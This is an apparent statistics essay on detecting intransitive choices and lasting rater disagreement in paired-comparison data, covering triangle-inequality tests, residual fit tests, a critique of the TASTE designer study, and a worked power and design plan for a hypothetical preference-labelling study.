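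Like the test Kitamura and Stoye designed for purchases, the triangle inequality allows any mixture of rater types, so a violation would be evidence of circular choices, not of differences between raters. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model also satisfy the inequality, since they choose as if they drew a new ranking each time.

For Tversky's first participant, the sum for gambles a, d and e is 0.45 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, its standard error is about 0.16, so the sum is less than one standard error above the limit of 2. Six of this participant's ten triples exceed the limit, but they are not independent evidence because they share many of the same choices. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data and those of more than 20 other studies, and concluded that violations of the triangle inequality occur only about as often as a 5 percent test would produce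 by chance.

### Why inequalities need their own reference distribution

Tversky measured how much the likelihood fell when he set the probabilities that violated transitivity to 50 percent. He compared this drop with an ordinary chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each of those probabilities. That distribution is designed for null hypotheses that fix parameters at exact values, but transitivity only limits them to a range.

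Suppose the null hypothesis is that the sum is at most 2. If the true sum is 1.5, the sum in a large sample will almost never exceed 2, so the test statistic will nearly always be zero. If the true sum is exactly 2, the sample sum will exceed 2 about half the time. The 5 percent threshold is then 2.71, as in the test for a rater variance.

If two unrelated limits both hold exactly, a quarter of samples break neither, half break one and a quarter break both. The threshold is then 4.23, compared with 5.99 for an ordinary test with two degrees of freedom. Five gambles form ten overlapping triples, each with an upper and a lower limit. The correct mixture depends on how the triples overlap and on which limits the true probabilities reach, so analysts usually need simulation or specialised software. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* used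 the program QTEST for participants whose choices broke the inequalities. It also notes that for up to five options, choices fit a mixture of rankings if and only if they satisfy every triangle inequality.

### The dispute over the gambles

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone's choices are transitive. Suppose a person chooses in a circle in half of the sessions and follows the ranking c, b, a in the other half. The sum is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, so the average is 2 and the choices pass the test. Examining each session separately would reveal the circles. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011), a comment on Regenwetter and colleagues, points out that their approach assumes a new random draw from the mixture for every choice.

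Later studies also disagree about how common Tversky's pattern is. According to *Risky decision making*, recent attempts to replicate it have failed. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. These violations could still come from a mixture of rankings, so they don't settle whether people ever have cyclic preferences.

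### Counting cycles and measuring residuals

In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting the triples of items that form a cycle. If every pair's winner is chosen at random, a quarter of triples form a cycle on average, since two of the eight equally likely results are cycles.

The number of cycles is a poor measure of how far choices are from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who ranks items numbered 0 to 101 from highest to lowest, with one exception. Preferring item 0 to item 2 creates one cycle, while preferring item 0 to item 101 creates 100, although each exception changes only one pair. The count also ignores the size of each majority, so it can't detect a problem with shares like 70, 70 and 74 percent.

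Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, use these sizes. Their main test is for comparisons that record how much better one item is than another, as a points margin does in basketball. They fit a score μ to each item by least squares and add up the squared residuals:

R = Σ n(i,j) · [ average margin of i over j − (μ(i) − μ(j)) ]²

where n(i,j) is the number of comparisons between items i and j. For example, suppose a leads b by 1.0 on average, b leads c by 0.8, and a leads c by 0.9 instead of the expected 1.8. Least squares spreads the discrepancy of 0.9 equally over the three pairs, so each has a residual of 0.3 in size. With 20 comparisons per pair, R is 3 × 20 × 0.3² = 5.4. If single margins have a variance of 1 and normal errors, R follows a chi-squared distribution when the scores are right. The degrees of freedom are the number of compared pairs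 minus one less than the number of items, which here is 3 − 2 = 1. The threshold is 3.84, so the test rejects the scores, although there is no majority cycle.

Singh and Davidov compared the tests in a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons of each pair and two overlapping cyclic triples. The Kendall–Smith count detected the cycles 7.8 percent of the time, barely more than the 5 percent expected by chance. A version that counted triples but also used the margins detected them 49.6 percent of the time, and the residual test detected them 81.8 percent of the time.

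A test of this kind works only if the compared pairs form a closed loop, such as a with b, b with c and c with a. If raters compare only a with b and b with c, two score differences fit two average margins exactly, so every residual is zero. Singh and Davidov prove that the fit is exact for any connected set of comparisons without loops.

For votes, Singh and Davidov suggest comparing the observed shares with the fitted Bradley–Terry probabilities, though they do not find this version fully satisfactory. Dividing each squared residual by π(1 − π), where π is the fitted probability, gives the Pearson statistic used for the Vienna students. Makur and Singh (2024) developed another test for votes in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*. When every pair is compared k times, the smallest departure from the model that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk),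 where n is the number of items, so a few votes per pair can be enough if there are many items.

Neither test shows that raters differ. Singh and Davidov applied theirs to nine seasons of games between the 30 National Basketball Association teams, and it rejected the fitted scores in every season, even though no rater judged the games. A team may have a style that works better against some opponents than others. Makur and Singh also mention home advantage, which the ordinary Bradley–Terry model leaves out.

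Votes about language models have a similar problem. Visitors to LM Arena compare the same models many times, so the comparisons form loops. But suppose a third of visitors ask about code, a third about essays and a third about mathematics, and everyone ranks the models, from best to worst, a, b, c for code; b, c, a for essays; and c, a, b for mathematics. The votes would form the same two-thirds cycle as in the opening example, even though the visitors share the same standards. An analyst would need to test each kind of prompt separately before attributing a cycle to rater types.

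### TASTE: five designers and four images

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) used majority cycles to argue that designers do not fall into factions with incompatible tastes. They recruited two cohorts of five professional designers to judge images from four text-to-image models: FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite. One cohort judged the images on five aesthetic criteria, and the other on four criteria for how well they matched the prompt. Each criterion had its own 80 prompts. For each prompt, a designer compared the four images in pairs, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking.

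They report three statistics for each criterion. Kendall's τ compares two designers' rankings. It is the number of image pairs that both designers put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. The researchers average it over the ten pairs of designers. The majority share is the proportion of the five designers on the winning side of an image pair. The cycle rate is the proportion of prompts where the majority preferences among the four images contain a cycle.

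For comparison, they drew samples of the same size from sushi rankings, MovieLens film ratings, and the test set of HPSv2, a dataset of preferences about AI-generated images.

| Data | Average τ | Average majority share | Cycle rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics: overall | 0.159 | 74.4% | 15.0% |
| Aesthetics: mood and tone | 0.147 | 73.7% | 12.5% |
| Aesthetics: visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 73.4% | 8.7% |
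| Aesthetics: colour harmony | 0.103 | 72.3% | 13.8% |
| Aesthetics: typography | 0.119 | 73.3% | 7.5% |
| Descriptions: overall | 0.163 | 74.5% | 15.0% |
| Descriptions: colour accuracy | 0.144 | 74.1% | 11.3% |
| Descriptions: spatial accuracy | 0.182 | 75.0% | 15.0% |
| Descriptions: typography | 0.224 | 76.7% | 6.2% |
| Sushi | 0.144 | 73.9% | 10.7% |
| MovieLens | 0.216 | 76.4% | 14.6% |
| HPSv2, four best image models | 0.302 | 79.0% | 6.0% |
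| Random rankings | 0 | 68.8% | 21.1% |

The paper gives 62.5 percent as the average majority share for random rankings, but that is the probability of a three-to-two split. The correct average is 0.6 × 20/32 + 0.8 × 10/32 + 1 × 2/32 = 68.8 percent, so the designers' majorities are less impressive than the paper's comparison suggests.

Zhu and colleagues treat the three statistics as independent, but the first two depend only on how the five votes split. A unanimous pair contributes 1 to the average τ, a four-to-one split 0.2, and a three-to-two split −0.2.

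The null hypothesis is that every designer ranks the images at random. The measures of agreement reject it for all nine criteria, with p-values below one in ten billion. The designers therefore agree more than they would by chance, but they may still have different preferences. If four designers always gave the same ranking and the fifth always gave its reverse, the average τ would be 0.2, which is higher than the observed average for eight of the nine criteria.

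### What the cycle rate can't distinguish

Zhu and colleagues use the cycle rate to separate two explanations for partial agreement. They reason that factions would push the rate above the 21.1 percent expected from random rankings, while a weak shared preference with individual noise would push it below. All nine rates are below 21.1 percent, four of them significantly. Over all criteria, 84 of 720 prompts have a cycle, compared with about 152 expected at random. They conclude that there are no factions and that fitting a model with several rater types would reveal nothing.

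But factions can lower the cycle rate too. If five designers belong to two factions and each faction has a single ranking, one faction has at least three members. Its ranking wins every vote, so there is never a cycle. Even three factions of two, two and one members, with unrelated rankings, would produce a cycle for only 17 percent of prompts.

The argument still fails when noise is added. Suppose three designers belong to one faction and two to another, and the factions' rankings for each prompt are unrelated. Each designer follows their faction's ranking 61 percent of the time and otherwise ranks the images at random. The average τ is then 0.15, as in TASTE, and 13.8 percent of prompts have a cycle. If all five designers instead share one ranking and follow it 39 percent of the time, the average τ is again 0.15, and 13.4 percent of prompts have a cycle. In either case, an analyst should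 expect cycles in about 11 of 80 prompts.

The rates for sushi and films are also well below 21.1 percent, although people presumably have lasting differences in taste about both.

Larger samples of raters would not solve the problem. Suppose half of a population follows one Bradley–Terry model with scores s₁, and the other half follows another with scores s₂. For a given pair, let d₁ and d₂ be the two types' score differences between a and b. The majority prefers a if

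½σ(d₁) + ½σ(d₂) > ½

where σ is the logistic function. Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this is the same as σ(d₁) > σ(−d₂). The logistic function always rises, so the condition holds exactly when d₁ > −d₂, or d₁ + d₂ > 0. The majority therefore prefers whichever item has the higher total score s₁ + s₂. Ordering items by a single number can't produce a cycle, however strongly the two types disagree.

Two types of rater in unequal proportions can produce a cycle, but its majorities may be very narrow. Suppose 60 percent of raters give a, b and c scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the other 40 percent give them 0, 2 and 4. Then b beats a with 51.4 percent of the votes, c beats b with 51.4 percent, and a beats c with 53.6 percent. Each of the first two pairs would need more than 5,000 votes to put its majority two standard errors above 50 percent.

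The absence of majority cycles is weak evidence that raters agree. Testing whether the preference odds around a loop of items multiply to 1 is more sensitive, because a population split equally between two types of rater can fail this test without producing a majority cycle.

A better test for TASTE would use the designers' identities. In the example with two noisy factions, the average τ is 0.375 between designers in the same faction and zero between designers in different factions. If all the designers instead share one ranking and follow it equally often, every pair has the same expected τ of 0.15.

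Zhu and colleagues calculated τ for each pair of designers. In the aesthetics cohort, one designer was in the pair that disagreed most on all five criteria, and was never in the pair that agreed most. If the five designers were interchangeable, some designer would be in the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria in about 5 percent of studies, and would also never be in the most-agreeing pair in even fewer. This suggests a lasting difference between the designers, which could be in taste or in care. Repeat labels would help distinguish the two.

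## A planned annotation study: power and data design

Most of the datasets discussed so far lack at least one piece of information that a test for heterogeneity needs, and no analysis can recover it afterwards. A developer who has not yet collected labels can plan to record it. The study below is a hypothetical example with invented effect sizes.

The developer wants to know whether a new preference dataset contains persistent disagreement, and whether that disagreement carries over from one prompt to another. Every pair contains a concise response and a long one. Suppose votes on every pair split evenly and persistent disagreement, τ, is 0.1. Two raters then disagree 50 percent of the time, and a rater who judges the same pair twice changes their answer 45 percent of the time. Suppose a quarter of τ, or 0.025, comes from a lasting taste for one length. Half the raters then choose the concise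 response 58 percent of the time on average, and the other half choose it 42 percent of the time. The remaining three quarters of τ is specific to each pair.

### Detecting persistent disagreement

With answers coded as +1 and −1 and evenly split votes, the product of a rater's two answers to the same pair averages τ. Its variance is 1 if τ is 0, and 0.99 if τ is 0.1. For a one-sided test with a size of 5 percent and 80 percent power, the number of repeat pairs is

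n = (1.645 × √1 + 0.842 × √0.99)² / 0.1² ≈ 620

That is 1,240 labels in total. The repeat pairs can come from many different prompts because the test concerns only the average τ. Halving the effect to 0.05 would quadruple the number of labels needed.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a similar rule for testing whether raters prefer one AI model to another. The test needs about 2.63/δ² judgments, where δ is how far the true vote share is from 50 percent. Here raters match their earlier answer 55 percent of the time, so δ is 0.05 and the rule gives about 1,050 repeat pairs. The number is higher because Lee uses a two-sided test with 90 percent power.

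Lee recommends estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, but a pilot of that size is too noisy to set a budget when the effect is small. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a vote share of 56 percent, which implies a budget of 731. But the standard error of that share is 7 percentage points, so the pilot is compatible with no preference. It is safer to choose the smallest τ that would change the developer's plans and calculate the sample size from that.

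### Classifying every prompt

A developer might want to know which prompts divide people, and not just whether some do. This is a much harder task. Saravanan and colleagues consider a rule that assigns each prompt one of three actions: average away the noise, personalise, or ask a better question. The rule compares τ and the share of raters without a preference to chosen thresholds. For 100 prompts whose true values are all at least 0.1 from the thresholds, their formula guarantees a 95 percent chance of classifying every prompt correctly if each has

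32 / 0.1² × log(6 × 100 / 0.05) ≈ 30,000 repeat pairs

The guarantee also requires about 120,000 single labels and 1,900 labels with an option to abstain, which brings the total for the 100 prompts to roughly 18 million labels.

These numbers are sufficient, but far fewer labels could work. The proof splits the permitted error in τ between two estimates, which halves the margin for each, and then requires the estimates to stay within half the distance to the threshold. Each halving multiplies the sample size by four, so the two account for a factor of 16. The proof also uses an inequality that holds for any bounded measurement, and adds up the chances of error for all prompts as if no two errors could happen together. With evenly split votes, a direct calculation with the normal distribution gives about 1,200 repeat pairs per prompt.

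A lower bound on the number of repeat pairs can be just as loose. Lee shows that a test's false-alarm and miss probabilities must sum to at least ½e^(−K), where K measures how much information the judgments contain. Each repeat pair adds about 0.005 to K for the pooled test. The bound therefore requires at least 140 repeat pairs for a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 20 percent miss rate, but the pooled test actually needs 620.

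### Four ways to spend 2,400 labels

The second question, whether disagreement carries over from one prompt to another, does not require repeat labels. The analyst codes a choice of the concise response as +1 and a choice of the long one as −1, then multiplies each pair of answers that the same rater gives to different prompts. These products average 0.025 in the constructed population. A rater who answers k prompts supplies k(k − 1)/2 products, or 45 for ten prompts and 190 for twenty.

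The table gives the approximate power of one-sided 5 percent tests for different ways to allocate 2,400 labels. The calculations assume that the analyst already knows the votes split evenly.

| Design | Power to detect persistent disagreement | Power to detect carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts: 2,400 prompts, one label each, all from different raters | 5% | 5% |
| More raters per prompt: 240 prompts, ten labels each, all from different raters | 5% | 5% |
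| More prompts per rater: 120 raters, 20 prompts each | Only through carry-over | 94% |
| Repeats: 1,200 raters, one prompt each, answered twice | 97% | 5% |
| Mixed: 120 raters, 15 prompts each, five of them answered twice | 79% | 82% |

The first two designs can't detect either kind of disagreement, and their 5 percent is just the false-alarm rate. They are better for other purposes. If N prompts each get K labels, the variance of an overall average, such as one model's win rate, is

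(variance between prompts) / N + (variance within prompts) / (N × K)

With a fixed number of labels, N × K doesn't change, so the second term stays the same and the first term is smallest when every label is on a new prompt. This fits *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), in which one rating per document produced more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents.

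More raters per prompt help when the goal is to reproduce the whole distribution of opinions. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two AI models on five sets of labels. On every set, at least one performance measure could distinguish the models with 1,000 labels or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. Measures that depend on the full distribution of answers benefited most from additional raters. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they estimate different quantities.

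A developer could also follow *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), which suggests assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide opinion and fewer to items with a strong consensus. This could find disagreement with fewer labels, but the average τ would describe controversial prompts, not the whole dataset. To correct for this, the analyst would have to record each prompt's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly.

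### When the votes may not split evenly

In practice the developer won't know how popular each response is. Raters match their own earlier answers more often when one response is clearly better, so the analyst has to subtract the rate at which different raters match each other from the rate at which raters match themselves.

Saravanan and colleagues show that squaring a prompt's average answer to estimate that rate biases the estimate of τ downwards by (1 − μ²)/n, where μ is the average preference and n is the number of single labels. With six labels on an evenly split pair, the bias is 0.17, which is larger than the effect the study is designed to detect. Multiplying answers from different raters avoids this bias.

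The mixed design can provide these products if six raters judge each prompt and two of them answer it twice. Each prompt then has eight answers, which form two pairs from the same rater and 26 pairs from different raters. For the carry-over test, the analyst subtracts the average answer of the other five raters from each rater's first answer. Both corrections add noise, so with 2,400 labels the power falls to about 76 percent for persistent disagreement and 71 percent for carry-over.

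Increasing the study to 160 raters and 400 prompts, with 3,200 labels, raises these to about 86 and 80 percent. Each rater still judges 15 prompts and repeats five. The percentages are approximate, so the developer should check them before the study begins by running the planned analysis on simulated answers.

### Rare types

The constructed population has two equally common groups. A small group with strong tastes is harder to find with repeat labels. Suppose some raters choose the concise response 90 percent of the time and everyone else tosses a coin. If the first group has a share s, then

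τ = 0.64 × s(1 − s)

A share of 20 percent gives a τ of about 0.10, close to the value in the original plan. At 5 percent, τ is only 0.03, and the test would need about 6,700 repeat pairs. At 1 percent, it would need more than 150,000.

Asking each rater about more prompts is far more efficient in this case, because the rare raters stand out individually. A rater who is equally likely to choose either response has a 0.4 percent chance of choosing the concise one on at least 13 of 15 prompts, while a member of the rare group has an 82 percent chance. The analyst could reject the null hypothesis if at least three of the 160 raters choose the concise response that often. This test has a size of about 2 percent, and about 97 percent power if the group's share is 5 percent. It uses only the 2,400 first answers, but it works only if the group's taste carries over between prompts and the developer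 chose in advance to examine length.

Collecting more answers per rater does not help detect a group that has no members in the sample. If the group makes up 1 percent of the rater population, the developer needs about 300 raters to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one member. Identifying the number of types would require several raters of each type, and each rater would need to give at least the minimum number of labels that applied to the lottery types.

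### Rules for collecting the answers

**The study should store rater identities and mix the panels.** Both tests require a code that links each rater's answers. Ignoring these links can also make unrelated tests look too precise. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled chatbot safety ratings to test whether a deliberately degraded model was less accurate. With 5,000 labels, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when they accounted for it.

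They also examined toxicity labels collected in batches, in which the same people judged the same 20 comments. Accounting for the batches raised the number of labels needed to compare accuracy from 500 to 2,500. In the planned study, the developer should therefore avoid giving six people the same 15 prompts. If it assigns prompts at random instead, two raters will share about half a prompt on average, and no panel's habits will dominate the labels for a whole block of prompts.

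The developer should randomise the order of the two responses each time a rater sees them, and record the order so that an analyst can test separately for a habit of clicking on the left. If the order stays the same on the repeat, this habit raises the estimate of τ. If the order is always reversed, the habit lowers the estimate, because raters who have it contradict every earlier answer. If the order is random on both occasions, the habit produces matches half the time and favours neither conclusion.

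Separating the repeats from the first answers by days or weeks, with other prompts in between, reduces the risk that raters copy their earlier answers from memory. When the effect is this small, even a little copying can imitate it. Raters with no persistent disagreement who copied their first answer on 10 percent of repeats would match 55 percent of the time, the same rate as with a τ of 0.1. In a large study, the test would then almost certainly give a false positive.

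To check whether raters copy their earlier answers, the study could randomly assign half the repeats to a short delay and half to a long one. If matches are less common after the long delay, either raters were copying or their tastes changed. With 400 repeats at each delay, the difference between the two match rates has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so this comparison would detect only large effects.

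**Do not reward consistency.** In their work on monitoring raters, Liu and colleagues propose using duplicate comparisons to assess how carefully each person works, and basing pay on the result. In their model, a rater who judges carefully with probability η matches an earlier answer with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for inconsistency even in careful judgements. If δ is 0.1, raters who are careful 95 percent of the time match 93 percent of their answers, and those who are careful 80 percent of the time match 86 percent. Distinguishing these two levels for one person would take about 140 repeats, so five repeats are far too few.

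A bonus for matching answers would also give raters a reason to memorise their choices. Removing inconsistent raters afterwards would bias the study in the same direction, because it would keep the people with the highest match rates.

The study should offer a **"no preference" option**, which measures how many people have no opinion and can make the repeat test more efficient. If raters have no preference 20 percent of the time and say so, the analyst can code those answers as 0 instead of recording a random +1 or −1. This removes some noise without changing τ, and the required number of repeat pairs falls from 620 to about 390. The saving disappears if raters use the option to avoid reading the responses.

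If the concise response in a pair is usually the better one, careful raters will choose it more often than careless raters do, and this will look like a preference for brevity. The developer can balance length against quality by using an existing reward model to select pairs so that the concise response is better about half the time.

Some prompts should have three responses, with raters comparing all three pairs to form a loop. The two main tests don't need loops, but a test of the Bradley–Terry model's restrictions does. Singh and Davidov note that pairs with many more comparisons than others dominate such a test, so the votes should be spread evenly across the three pairs in each loop. Adding a third response to 50 prompts creates two new comparisons per prompt, which would take 600 more labels with six raters per comparison.

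### Privacy

Storing rater codes makes raters easier to identify. Only about one in five pairs of prompts would have any rater who judged both, so someone who knows two prompts that a colleague judged could usually find that colleague's record, even without a name. The record would reveal the colleague's other answers, some of which may concern politics, religion or health. Adding age, country and occupation makes identification easier still.

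Pandita, Welty and colleagues note that public benchmarks often omit persistent rater identifiers. A developer could keep the linked answers private and publish the vote counts for each prompt, along with each rater's number of matching repeats and sum of carry-over products. Other researchers could then recalculate most of the results, but they couldn't search for tastes the developer had not considered. Giving approved researchers access to the linked data would allow such searches, but this would require running an access system.

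The developer should store the table that connects codes to names or payment accounts separately, and delete it after the repeat session. Before raters agree to take part, they need to know that the study links their answers.

### Multiple tests and confirmation

A Bonferroni correction for the two main tests would require about 27 percent more labels for the same power. Alternatively, the developer can decide in advance to test persistent disagreement first and to test carry-over only if the first result is significant. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5 percent without changing either threshold. However, the study can then detect carry-over only if both tests are significant, and the chance of that is about 0.86 × 0.80, or 69 percent.

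Testing for tastes in ten features, such as length, formatting and tone, with a Bonferroni correction would require almost twice as many labels for each feature as testing only one. Testing the 400 prompts separately would be pointless, because each has only two repeat pairs.

If the developer has no particular feature in mind and uses half the raters to find one, the confirmatory test on the remaining 80 would have only about 58 percent power for the constructed effect. Recruiting a second sample of 160 raters would restore power to about 80 percent.

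The confirmation should also use new prompts, since a feature that predicts choices on one set of prompts may reflect that set's topics. When Khorasani and colleagues train models on preference data, they similarly put all comparisons of the same prompt in the same fold, so that no model scores a prompt it was trained on.

### The budget

Suppose each comparison takes three minutes, and a fifth of the raters don't return for the second session. The developer would need to recruit 200 people to get 160 complete records. The raters would produce 3,000 labels in the first session and 800 in the second, which would take 190 hours in total. At an assumed wage of 20 dollars an hour, this would cost 3,800 dollars, not counting the optional loops or a second sample.

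People who return may be more conscientious than those who leave, so the developer should compare the two groups' first answers. If the answers differ, the estimate of τ applies only to the people who returned.

At the same wage, classifying 100 prompts individually would cost about 240,000 dollars for the repeat labels alone, even using the direct calculation's figure of 1,200 repeat pairs per prompt. The developer can't use the pooled study to identify which prompts divide people, but can use it to judge whether looking for them is worth that expense.
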